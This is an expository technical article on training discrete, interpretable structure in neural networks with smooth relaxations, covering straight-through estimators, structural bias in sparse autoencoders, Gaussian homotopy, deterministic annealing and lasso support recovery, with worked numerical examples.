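# Learning discrete, interpretable structure in neural networks with smooth relaxations

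## Why discrete structure is hard to train and what a relaxation does

A relaxation is a smooth optimization problem that researchers solve in place of a discrete one. In machine learning, the discrete problem is usually to choose which input variables a model should use, which connections in a neural network to remove, or which parts of the network carry out a given behaviour. Each candidate is either included or excluded. Such selections make a network smaller and can give a person a short list of parts to inspect. However, neural networks learn by a method that needs smooth functions, so the selection has to be softened or approximated during training. The softened problem can have a different answer from the discrete one, which matters a good deal when the aim is to find out what a network contains, not just to shrink it.

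### Gradient descent and the hard threshold

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss L measures how badly the network does on its training data, and gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer runs the network on some examples (the forward pass), then works back through the computation with the chain rule to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight (the backward pass). It then moves each weight θ a little against its derivative, to θ − η · dL/dθ, where η is the step size. Because this update uses only the derivative at the current weights, a weight whose derivative is zero does not move, even if a much better value is nearby.

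A hard threshold has zero slope almost everywhere. Let H(s) be 0 when s is below zero and 1 when s is above it, and suppose the right output is 1, so that the loss is L = (H(s) − 1)². The loss is 1 at both s = −0.5 and s = −0.4. The chain rule gives dL/ds = 2(H(s) − 1) · H′(s) = −2 · 0 = 0 at both points, although raising s from −0.5 by slightly more than 0.5 would reduce the loss to 0. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, attribute the field's early switch from hard-threshold neurons to smooth ones to this flatness. They add that corners in a function do little harm, since networks with kinked activation functions train well.

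The usual fix is to replace H with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve g(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s/τ)). A high temperature τ gives a gentle slope, and as τ approaches zero the curve approaches the hard threshold. In the example above, where s = −0.5, the soft gate and its derivative have the following values.

| Temperature τ | Gate value g | dL/ds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | −0.75 |
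| 0.1 | 0.007 | −0.13 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻²² | −4 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The derivative is always negative, so gradient descent correctly raises s. But the derivative's magnitude is greatest at an intermediate temperature and close to zero when the gate is nearly hard. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), which softens the workings of an old games console, shows the same pattern in the gradient through a softened program branch. Trainability (how well gradient descent can optimize a formulation) therefore trades off against crispness (how close the learned structure comes to exact on/off choices). Other curves make this tradeoff differently. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), which describes two software libraries of softened operations, includes polynomial curves that equal exactly 0 below −τ and exactly 1 above τ, so they are crisp outside that band but have zero gradient there.

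*Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023), a book-length survey, derives the sigmoid from the hard threshold in two steps. The hard threshold chooses z from {0, 1} to maximize z · s. The first step lets z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves the answer unchanged except at s = 0. The second adds an entropy term, −z log z − (1 − z) log(1 − z), which is largest at z = 1/2 and so favors intermediate values. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = log z − log(1 − z), and solving for z gives the sigmoid with τ = 1.

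All of this assumes that the rest of the computation can use the output of a half-open gate. This is true of an if-else branch. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) writes the softened branch as g times one outcome plus (1 − g) times the other, so the derivative with respect to g depends on how far the two outcomes differ. Both branches must run to compute this sum. Other choices can't be blended this way. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* gives the example of a model that writes a program and executes it, since no compiler can run a mixture of two programs.

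### Penalties, masks and top-k

Researchers commonly train a model to have few active parts by adding a penalty to the loss, scaled by a strength λ. The L0 penalty counts the nonzero entries of a vector θ. The L1 penalty sums their absolute values, Σ|θⱼ|, and an Lp penalty first raises each absolute value to the power p, giving Σ|θⱼ|ᵖ. The set of nonzero entries, called the support, is the structure that the procedure selects.

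L0 is what people usually mean by sparsity, but it is flat away from zero and jumps at zero, so it has the same defect as the hard threshold. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks Through L0 Regularization*, also point out that n weights have 2ⁿ possible on/off patterns, too many to search. L1 is the classic relaxation of L0. It has a usable slope, but it also shrinks the weights it keeps. For a single weight with loss ½(θ − 3)² and λ = 1, L1 moves the minimum from 3 to 2, while L0 leaves it at 3 because the total loss including the penalty is 1 there and 4.5 at zero. Lowering p from 1 towards 0 reduces the shrinkage of large values but makes the penalty non-convex, so gradient descent may settle in different minima depending on where it starts.

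A mask separates the choice of which weights to keep from their values. Each weight becomes a product θⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is 1 to keep the weight and 0 to remove it. The L0 penalty is then the sum of the mask entries. Relaxing the mask means letting each zⱼ take any value between 0 and 1.

The top-k operator keeps the k largest entries of a vector and sets the rest to zero, so top-2 turns (3, 1, 0.5, 2) into (3, 0, 0, 2). Gradients reach only the kept entries and none of the others, even those just below the cutoff. When the task is to pick exactly one option, the standard soft substitute is softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Wu (2022) notes in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* that softmax does not produce exact zeros and ones at any temperature, which has led researchers to alternatives that can, such as sparsemax.

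### Three ways to train a discrete choice

The simplest approach is to train a soft version throughout and round it at the end. Every gradient is then the exact gradient of the soft problem, and *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* describes such methods as among the most stable to train, because they are ordinary smooth networks. The risk is in the rounding, which changes all the gates at once after the network has learned to work with values such as 0.4 or 0.7.

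Annealing spreads that change over training. The researcher starts with a high temperature or a mild penalty, then gradually lowers the temperature or strengthens the penalty, so that the network adapts as its choices harden. As the table above shows, under any such schedule a gate that is still on the wrong side when the temperature gets low will probably stay there, because its gradient has vanished.

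The remaining option keeps the hard function in the forward pass and uses an approximate derivative, called a surrogate gradient, in the backward pass. The best-known version is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio and colleagues credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In the backward pass, it treats the hard threshold as the identity function, whose derivative is 1. In the running example, the output at s = −0.5 is 0 and the derivative of the loss with respect to that output is −2, so the estimator passes −2 straight to s. With a step size of 0.1, s moves to −0.3, then −0.1, then 0.1. At 0.1 the output becomes 1, the loss falls to zero, and s stops changing. The trained network needs no rounding because the forward pass used the hard threshold throughout training.

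However, −2 is not the derivative of anything in the problem. Bengio and colleagues work with neurons that switch on at random with a given probability, so the expected loss has a true gradient. They call the method "clearly a biased estimator", meaning that its average differs from that gradient. They write that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but that this is not guaranteed once gradients pass back through more hidden layers.

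The straight-through version still did well in their small experiment. They trained a network with 2,000 gating units, each meant to be active about 10% of the time, to recognize handwritten digits. The straight-through version reached a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven they compared, while a version that used an unbiased gradient estimator reached 1.89%. Unbiased estimators of this kind sample hard choices at random and learn from the resulting losses, and they tend to be very noisy. The experiment used only one dataset, but low bias in the gradient evidently does not guarantee a better network. Later theoretical work examines why a wrong gradient works at all, in the case of quantized weights.

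### How a relaxation can go wrong

A network may perform poorly after rounding for several reasons. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) separates these reasons for networks in which training selects a Boolean function, such as AND or OR, for each unit. The definitions also apply to any relaxation that includes the hard networks as special cases. "Loss" here means expected loss on the task.

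| Gap | Definition | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training gap | Loss of the trained soft network minus loss of the best soft network | Zero or positive |
| Relaxation gap | Loss of the best soft network minus loss of the best hard network | Zero or negative |
| Discretization gap | Loss after rounding minus loss before rounding | Either |
| Discrete optimality gap | Loss of the rounded network minus loss of the best hard network | Zero or positive |

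The discrete optimality gap is the sum of the other three. The relaxation gap cannot be positive, because every hard network is also a soft one. When it is strongly negative, the best soft network relies on in-between values that no hard network can reproduce.

Much of the engineering effort goes into the discretization gap, which is easy to measure: round the network and see what happens. But Gerlach stresses that closing it does not make the rounded network the best hard network. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has two components, each with a gate, and the loss is 1 with both gates shut, 0.3 with only A open, 0.1 with only B open and 0.5 with both open. The natural soft version, with gates a and b between 0 and 1, is

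L(a, b) = 1 − 0.7a − 0.9b + 1.1ab.

If gradient descent starts at a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the derivative of the loss is −0.37 for a and +0.09 for b, so a rises to 1 and b falls to 0. Training ends with only A open, at a loss of 0.3. Both gates are already exactly 0 or 1, so rounding changes nothing and the discretization gap is zero. Opening only B would have given a loss of 0.1, so the entire shortfall of 0.2 is a training gap, which nobody would notice without already knowing about B. When gradient descent starts at a = b = 0.5 instead, it finds B.

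A procedure that always began near the first starting point would choose A every time. This is structural bias, a systematic preference for some discrete structures over others that do as well or better on the sharp objective. It does not necessarily hurt performance. If A alone and B alone both gave a loss of 0.3, all four gaps could be zero while training still returned A on every run, so measuring the loss would not reveal the bias. This is harmless if the goal is only a small network, but it is a serious problem for someone who reads the result as an account of how the model works.

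### Three tests for structural bias

The most direct test is to plant a known structure and see whether the method recovers it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The experiment builds artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, then gives the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Three designs explained 67–73% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the true features, which suggests that good reconstruction is poor evidence that a method has found the right parts. A fourth design, which uses top-k, recovered nearly all of the true features in one of the settings.

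Networks built to contain a known structure may not resemble naturally trained ones. Researchers can compile a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and so know its circuit, the part of the network that carries out the computation. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that compiled networks are too unlike trained ones to calibrate circuit-finding methods, and instead trains transformers to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights closer to natural ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider the usual artificial data for autoencoders too small and unrealistic, and their *SynthSAEBench* offers a larger set with correlated and hierarchical features. Even so, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports continuing doubt that results on synthetic benchmarks transfer to naturally trained transformers. For those transformers, according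 to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit to test against.

The known answer can also be ambiguous. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that the "true" circuit of a compiled transformer depends on whether one removes a component by setting its output to zero or by substituting its output on a different input. Three circuit-finding algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly under one definition but not fully under the other.

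An easier test, which needs no known answer, is to train the same method several times from different random seeds, which set the starting weights, and compare the structures. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the features recurred across seeds for autoencoders with 131,000 dictionary entries trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. With so little overlap, no single run can be read as a complete list of the model's features.

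A strong bias can make training runs agree even when they haven't found meaningful structure. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, studied two models that learn to arrange the words of a sentence into a tree while training only on a reasoning task. One learned from sampled choices, the other with a straight-through estimator. In one configuration, separate runs of the sampling model agreed with each other at 98.5 on a 100-point scale, against 32.6 for random trees. They agreed because nearly every tree was the same trivial chain, built by joining words from left to right regardless of what they were. Runs of the straight-through model agreed at only 41.2, yet the best runs of the two models had almost identical test accuracy, 67.4% and 67.5%. The models also differ in architecture, so the difference in agreement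 cannot be attributed to the estimator alone. Wu reports that both models did badly on artificial arithmetic expressions that are easy to solve with the right tree and hard without it, and that a later version of the sampling model, with less noisy gradients and better coordination between its parts, solved them almost perfectly.

Low agreement between runs can also mislead. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use a synthetic model to show that autoencoders can recover the same low-dimensional subspace on every run but split it into different features each time. A feature-by-feature comparison would count this as failure.

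The most direct test of relaxations is to train several of them on the same problem and compare what they select at equal sparsity. Sparsity must be equal because a method that keeps more parts will usually fit better and overlap more with everything else. In a comparison of this kind, Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than top-k ones, even with sparsity controlled. If two relaxations repeatedly select different structures under these conditions, the choice of relaxation is affecting the result. The comparison does not show which of them is right, or whether either is, and two relaxations that agree may share a bias. Performance scores are weak evidence for choosing between them because, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out, one can check whether a benchmark score tracks an autoencoder's true quality only on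 synthetic models, where the true features are known.

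## Homotopy optimization: following a minimum as smoothing is removed

Annealing hardens a network's choices gradually. Homotopy optimization, also known as continuation or graduated optimization, applies the same idea to an entire objective. The researcher minimizes a heavily smoothed version, reduces the smoothing a little, minimizes again starting from the previous solution, and repeats until no smoothing is left. Researchers hope that the heavily smoothed version has only one minimum and that following it leads to a good minimum of the original objective.

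The most common way to smooth is Gaussian averaging. For an objective f and a width σ, let

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σz)],

where z is a vector of independent standard normal random numbers. The value at x is then the average of f over a Gaussian neighborhood of x. Gaussian homotopy starts with a σ large enough to leave a single minimum and shrinks σ to zero.

Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster (2024), in *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)*, illustrate this with f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + cos(2πx), a curve with two broad valleys covered in ripples. Apart from a constant, averaging turns it into

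x⁴ + (6σ² − 2)x² + e^(−2π²σ²) cos(2πx).

The ripples shrink to 17% of their height at σ = 0.3 and to 0.7% at σ = 0.5. The whole curve is convex above about σ = 0.58. Ordinary gradient descent from x = 1.5 stops in a ripple at x = 1.37, where f = −0.92. Gaussian homotopy from the same point moves close to x = 0 at σ = 0.6, then to about x = 0.5 at σ = 0.5, and ends at x = 0.54, one of the curve's two mirror-image lowest points, where f = −1.47.

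### From hand-built sequences to Gaussian averaging

An early version of the method dealt with a discrete choice. Blake and Zisserman (1987), in *Visual Reconstruction*, wanted to fit a smooth curve u to noisy data d while allowing a few sharp breaks, such as the edges of objects in an image. They gave each gap between neighboring points an on/off variable lᵢ, equal to 1 for a break, and minimized

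Σ(uᵢ − dᵢ)² + λ²Σ(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)²(1 − lᵢ) + αΣlᵢ.

The last term is an L0 penalty on the number of breaks. A jump of size t adds λ²t² to the objective without a break and α with one, so each gap contributes whichever is smaller. Taking this minimum eliminates the on/off variables, but the resulting function is flat for large jumps and can have up to 2ᴺ local minima for N gaps.

Blake and Zisserman designed a rounded version of this cost that makes the total convex, then sharpened it in a few steps, a procedure they called graduated non-convexity. The starting point does not matter, because the first function in the sequence has only one minimum. But someone has to design the rounded cost for each new problem. In 1995, *Surface Reconstruction* presented two automatic ways to make such functions convex, both based on Gaussian averaging.

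Other paths are possible. The lasso path in sparse regression follows a solution as the strength of an L1 penalty changes, and some researchers train sparse transformers by gradually lowering the number of nonzero weights. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) points out that any objective has infinitely many convex starting functions, with infinitely many routes from them back to the objective, and that the quality of the result depends critically on the choice. It argues for Gaussian averaging, citing a proof that it is in one sense the best way to make a function convex. However, it need not lead to the function's lowest minimum.

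### Two wells

A small example shows how the path can go wrong. Let f have two Gaussian wells, a narrow one at x = 0 with depth 1 and width 0.1, and a wide one at x = 10 with depth 0.6 and width 1. Width here means the standard deviation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation* (Mobahi and Fisher, 2015) gives a formula which implies that averaging multiplies the depth of a well of width s by s/√(s² + σ²).

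| σ | Depth of narrow well | Depth of wide well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 0.135 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

At σ = 4 the averaged curve has a single minimum, at x = 9.9, so the path starts in the wide well wherever gradient descent begins. By σ = 3 there is a separate minimum near the narrow well, but the path is already in the wide one. The narrow well becomes deeper only when σ falls below about 0.135. By then the curve between the wells is almost flat, with no slope to carry the solution across, so the procedure ends at a value of −0.6 instead of −1.

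This happens because Gaussian averaging obeys the heat equation. As σ grows, f_σ(x) changes at a rate of σ times the sum of the second derivatives of f_σ at x. Averaging therefore raises the bottom of a well at a rate proportional to the curvature there, which is initially 100 for the narrow well and 0.6 for the wide one. Here, smoothing removes the deeper well first because it is narrow, whereas Starnes and colleagues remark that this kind of smoothing removes shallow minima regardless of width.

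The effect is much stronger in high dimensions. In d dimensions, Mobahi and Fisher's formula raises the shrinkage factor to the power d. With the same original depths and widths in ten dimensions, the smoothed depths at σ = 1 are about 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.02, and their order doesn't reverse until σ falls to 0.033.

### When a preference for wide basins helps

Gaussian homotopy thus favors wide basins over deep ones. This can be a benefit, because f_σ is also the expected loss when random noise of size σ disturbs the solution. If rounding moves x by 0.3, a solution at the bottom of the narrow well keeps a depth of only 0.01, while one at the bottom of the wide well keeps 0.57. The wide well is therefore better for a network that will be rounded, compressed or run on imprecise hardware. Some researchers also seek wide minima because they expect networks in them to perform better on new data. Starnes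 and colleagues cite one such method, Entropy-SGD. Its developers found that Gaussian averaging differs from their approach and can create an artificial minimum between two sharp valleys. For instance, two equal wells of width 0.1 that are one unit apart merge into a single minimum midway between them when σ is above 0.49. The artificial minimum disappears as σ shrinks, but by then it may have influenced which valley the path enters.

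Homotopy's bias toward wide minima is a fault when the aim is to find the best discrete structure. A structure that works only when several weights take precise values has a narrow minimum, however low its loss. If another structure works acceptably over a broad range of weights, homotopy will tend to return that one every time.

Width also depends on how the network is parameterized. In a layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the width of the basin without changing what the network computes. A preference for wide basins is therefore not simply a preference for robust or natural structures.

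### What the guarantees require

Mobahi and Fisher proved an upper bound on the value of f at the end of the path. The bound is a weighted sum of the smoothed function's minimum and √α, where α, which they call the "optimization complexity", measures how much rapid variation the objective contains. They show how to calculate α when f is a sum of Gaussian bumps. The proof assumes that f becomes convex under heavy smoothing and that a continuous path of stationary points (points with zero gradient) leads back to σ = 0. Such a path is certain to exist if the matrix of second derivatives never becomes singular along it. Even then, the final value may be higher than the global minimum of f. For the loss of a trained network, researchers generally have neither a convenient formula for α nor a proof that the path exists.

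Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, do guarantee the global minimum, for a restricted class of functions. They average f uniformly over a ball of radius δ instead of over a Gaussian, and halve δ at each stage. The function must meet two conditions for every δ:

- when δ halves, the minimizer moves by no more than δ/2;
- within 3δ of its minimizer, the averaged function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as a fixed quadratic bowl.

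Together, these ensure that each stage ends at a good starting point for the next. If the new radius is r, the algorithm finishes the old stage within r/2 of the old minimizer, and the new minimizer is at most r from the old one. The algorithm therefore starts the new stage within 1.5r of the new minimizer, well inside the bowl of radius 3r. With high probability, it gets within ε of the global minimum in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. It never has to compute an average, because the gradient at a randomly shifted point is an unbiased estimate of the averaged gradient.

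The two-well function violates the first condition. At a radius of about 0.2, the lowest point of the averaged curve jumps ten units from the wide well to the narrow one, but the condition allows it to move at most 0.2.

Hazan and colleagues also trained a network with 30 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent often stalled, and plots of the loss around the stalling points showed a narrow valley that disappeared when they averaged the loss over a radius of δ = 7. Their graduated method, which started from that radius, progressed faster and reached a much better solution. The result is encouraging, but the plots cover only two directions in a space of more than 3,000 dimensions, so they do not establish either condition.

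An ordinary layer cannot meet both conditions over a region that treats its units alike, such as a ball around zero. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss and every averaged version of it are symmetric under the swap. At the largest δ, strong convexity permits only one minimizer, which the swap must therefore leave unchanged, so the two units have identical weights. When smoothing is reduced from δ to δ/2, the new minimizer and its swapped copy lie within δ of each other, inside a ball of radius 1.5δ that can contain only one minimizer. The two units must again be identical, and the same argument applies at every later stage. Both conditions can hold only if some global minimum gives every hidden unit the same weights, which would make a layer of 30 units no better than a single unit.

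The conditions might still hold in a smaller region around one good solution. But Iwakiri, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization* that the conditions cover only a small part of non-convex functions and are difficult to check for any particular function. Hazan and colleagues leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

### Deterministic annealing and splitting paths

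Gaussian averaging doesn't help in the earlier two-gate example, where opening only gate B is best. The soft loss is linear in each gate value, a and b, so independent noise in them averages out and f_σ is the same as f for every σ. Smoothing does work if we instead subtract each gate's entropy, multiplied by a temperature τ, from the loss. This is the same entropy term that turned the hard threshold into a sigmoid. At τ = 1 the only minimum is at a = 0.51 and b = 0.58. Lowering τ moves it to (0.42, 0.75) at τ = 0.4 and (0.13, 0.98) at τ = 0.2, and it ends with only B open. This happens from any starting point, including the one from which plain gradient descent led to A.

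*Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (Rose, 1998) applies this approach to clustering. The task is to place a fixed number of centers so that the average squared distance from each data point to its center is small. The ordinary algorithm repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest center and moves each center to the mean of its points, which often leads to a poor local minimum. Deterministic annealing instead assigns a point x to a center y with probability proportional to exp(−|x − y|²/T), moves each center to the mean of the points weighted by these probabilities, and gradually lowers the temperature T.

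At high temperature T, every center sits at the mean of the data. As T falls, the centers separate in a series of sudden splits. We can find the temperature of the first split for one-dimensional data with mean 0 and variance v by placing two centers at +e and −e, where e is tiny. A point x belongs to the center at +e with probability about 1/2 + xe/T. The weighted mean of that center's points is then 2ve/T, so each round of the algorithm multiplies the separation by 2v/T. The separation shrinks to zero when T is above 2v and grows when T is below it, so the first split occurs at T = 2v.

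Rose proves that, in several dimensions, a cluster splits along its direction of largest variance when T falls to twice that variance. If the data have variance 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, the first split occurs at T = 18, along the axis with variance 9. Each new cluster then has its own critical temperature.

This order can hide structure that a person would notice. Suppose the points are spread smoothly along the long axis but form two tight clumps, at −1 and +1, along the short one. With only two centers, annealing divides the long axis and cuts each clump in half. This split is right for squared distance, since the long axis contributes most of the error, but it misses the natural groups. The objective causes the bias here, not the relaxation.

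A split also leaves more than one path to follow. The old minimum becomes unstable, and a small perturbation determines which branch the solution takes. The rippled curve splits this way at σ = 0.58, where the minimum at x = 0 is replaced by one on each side. Gradient descent from x = 1.5 arrives slightly to the right of zero, so it ends in the right-hand valley. The matrix of second derivatives is singular at a split, so Mobahi and Fisher's sufficient condition for a path fails there. In the basic version of deterministic annealing, the result also depends on how many coincident centers go to each side of a split. Rose corrects this by weighting each cluster by its share of the data, which makes the outcome independent of the starting point.

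Rose compared this version with the ordinary algorithm on data from six Gaussian clusters of different sizes and spreads. Annealing reached a mean squared error of 5.7. The ordinary algorithm, run from 25 random starts, reached 6.4 once and ended at 12.5 in 80% of runs. On nine overlapping clusters, annealing gave 32.9, while repeated ordinary runs gave between 33.5 and 40.3. Both tests use small artificial datasets, and neither shows that 5.7 or 32.9 is the global minimum.

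### Single-loop methods and transformed objectives

Standard Gaussian homotopy takes a lot of computation because it runs a full minimization at every value of σ. Iwakiri and colleagues instead take one gradient step in x, reduce σ slightly, for example by multiplying it by 0.999, and repeat. In a second version, the derivative of f_σ with respect to σ helps determine how much to reduce σ. Treating σ as another variable makes sense because f_σ is an average of f, which can never be lower than the minimum of f. Minimizing over x and σ together therefore leads back to σ = 0 and the original problem.

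Their method reaches a point where the gradient is smaller than ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², the same rate as gradient descent, if the reduction in σ is well tuned and neither f nor its gradient changes too abruptly. Starnes and colleagues obtain similar rates while limiting how abruptly only one of them, f or its gradient, can change. These results guarantee a stationary point, which could be the bottom of the wide well in the two-well example. In experiments, Iwakiri and colleagues' method converged faster than a double-loop version and found better solutions than methods based on plain gradient descent.

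Two methods from 2026 address the preference for wide wells more directly by giving low values of f more weight in the average. Gal, Wu Fung and Haber (2026), in *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy*, replace f_σ(x) with

−λ log E[exp(−f(x + σz)/λ)].

The gradient is then a weighted average in which points with a low f count exponentially more. Which well is deeper after smoothing depends on λ. In the two-well example at σ = 1, setting λ = 0.1 gives depths of about 0.66 for the narrow well and 0.51 for the wide one, so the narrow well remains deeper. With λ = 1 the depths are 0.14 and 0.44, and the wide well is again deeper. Gal and colleagues' theorems relate the new objective to known smoothing methods, one of them when λ = σ², which is 1 in this example. The theorems do not guarantee that the path reaches the global minimum.

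In practice, an algorithm has to estimate the average from random samples, so it misses any well that no sample hits. At σ = 1 in one dimension, about 8% of samples drawn around the narrow well's center fall within 0.1 of it. In ten dimensions, only about one in a hundred billion is that close in every coordinate. Gal and colleagues report strong results on high-dimensional test functions and sparse recovery problems, but an isolated narrow well would still be very hard to find.

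Jang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization*, keep σ fixed and do not follow a path. They write the task as maximization and transform f before averaging it, for example into e^(θf), where a larger θ makes high values stand out more. With θ = 1/λ, this exponential version has the same optimum as Gal and colleagues' objective at equal σ, because taking a logarithm does not move the optimum. They also allow averaging distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian, which sample distant points more often. They prove that, for a bounded function on a bounded region, every stationary point of the averaged objective lies near the global optimum if θ is large enough. They credit Xu (2025) with the first guarantee of this kind for a single-loop method, and reduce the number of steps needed from order d⁴/ε² to d²/ε², where d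 is the number of variables and ε is the target for the squared gradient.

Unlike the earlier guarantees, this one does not require the minimizer to move smoothly as the averaging narrows. But how large θ must be depends on f, and a large θ makes the gradient estimates noisier. In Jang and colleagues' one-dimensional test, the plain exponential transform worked only in a narrow range of θ, while their own transforms worked over several orders of magnitude. The dependence on d is a serious obstacle for neural networks, since d² is a trillion for a network with a million weights.

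## Sparse linear regression: when a smooth penalty picks the right variables

Linear regression predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of candidate variables. If only a few matter, the discrete problem is to find which ones. Researchers have studied one relaxation of this problem, the lasso, closely enough to calculate its structural bias. The lasso is convex, so a solver can reach its global minimum from any starting point. If the variables selected at that minimum are wrong, the error comes from the relaxation rather than the training.

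Let X be the matrix whose columns are the candidate variables, and let b be the vector of their coefficients. Best-subset regression minimizes

½‖y − Xb‖² + λ · (number of nonzero bⱼ).

The first term is half the sum of squared errors and the second is an L0 penalty. Loh and Wainwright (2014), in *Support recovery without incoherence*, note that problems of this kind may be NP-hard even to approximate. The lasso replaces the count with an L1 penalty:

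½‖y − Xb‖² + λ Σ|bⱼ|.

Solving this for every λ, from very large down to zero, gives the lasso path. All coefficients start at zero, and variables enter the model as λ falls.

The L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients and, more seriously, can lead to the wrong support. If the lasso finds the right support S with the right signs, its coefficients are those of an ordinary least-squares fit on S, minus λ(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹sign(b_S), where X_S contains only the columns in S. For perpendicular columns of length 1, this is the same shift by λ as in the earlier single-weight example. *Sparse Recovery via Differential Inclusions* (Osher, Ruan and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier result that every convex penalty biases its estimates. The same shrinkage affects sparse autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. In regression, refitting the selected variables without a penalty removes the shrinkage, but it does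 not correct a wrong support.

### A variable that never leaves

Let x₁, x₂ and x₄ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let y = x₁ + x₂. The candidates are x₁, x₂ and a third variable that resembles both of them:

x₃ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ + √0.28 x₄.

The vector x₄ is the part of x₃ unrelated to y, and is not itself a candidate. The three candidates' inner products with y are 1, 1 and 1.2, and these are proportional to their correlations with y. The variable with the largest inner product enters the lasso path first, so x₃ enters at λ = 1.2.

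| λ | Coefficient of x₁ and of x₂ | Coefficient of x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Once λ falls below 0.7, x₁ and x₂ enter, but x₃ keeps a coefficient of 5λ/7. The support goes from x₃ alone to all three variables and is never {x₁, x₂} for positive λ. Best-subset regression also selects x₃ alone when λ is between 0.28 and 0.72, because x₃ is the best single predictor. Below 0.28 it switches to x₁ and x₂, each with a coefficient of 1. Selecting x₃ first was therefore reasonable, and the lasso's error is failing to drop it later.

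To see why, suppose a solution uses only x₁ and x₂. Adding x₃ with a small coefficient c and lowering the other two coefficients by 0.6c each reduces the sum of absolute coefficients by 0.2c, and so reduces the penalty by 0.2λc. The prediction changes only along x₄, which adds 0.14c² to the loss. For small enough c, the penalty falls by more than the loss rises, however small λ is. Their total is lowest at c = 5λ/7, which is the coefficient of x₃ on the lasso path.

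At λ = 0 there is no penalty to save and the right answer returns. This is of little practical use. If y contains any noise, least squares gives all three variables nonzero coefficients. If there are more variables than observations, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, and as λ approaches zero the lasso approaches the one with the smallest L1 norm. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, give an example with two observations and three unknowns:

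2b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ + 2b₃ = 1.

The sparsest solution is (0, 1, 0), with an L1 norm of 1. But (1/3, 0, 1/3) also fits and has an L1 norm of 2/3, so L1 minimization selects two wrong variables and leaves out the right one.

Repeated runs would not expose either error. Both L1 problems have a single solution at each penalty, so every run would agree.

### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso can find the right support. Take an irrelevant variable and regress it on the relevant ones. Multiply each resulting coefficient by the sign, +1 or −1, of that relevant variable's true effect on y, and add up the products. The irrepresentable condition requires the absolute value of this sum to be below 1 for every irrelevant variable:

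|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1.

Here β₁ contains the true nonzero coefficients, C₁₁ contains the covariances among the relevant variables, and C₂₁ those between the irrelevant and relevant ones. For x₃ the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. This is the same 1.2 as in the earlier exchange, which reduced the penalty because one unit of coefficient on x₃ replaced 1.2 units of the other coefficients.

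The signs of the coefficients matter as well as the correlations. If y were x₁ − x₂, the sum would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and x₃ would never enter. Zhao and Yu simulated both situations with 1,000 noisy observations and an x₃ built with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The lasso selected x₃ first and never dropped it when the true coefficients were 2 and 3, but excluded it at a suitable penalty when they were −2 and 3.

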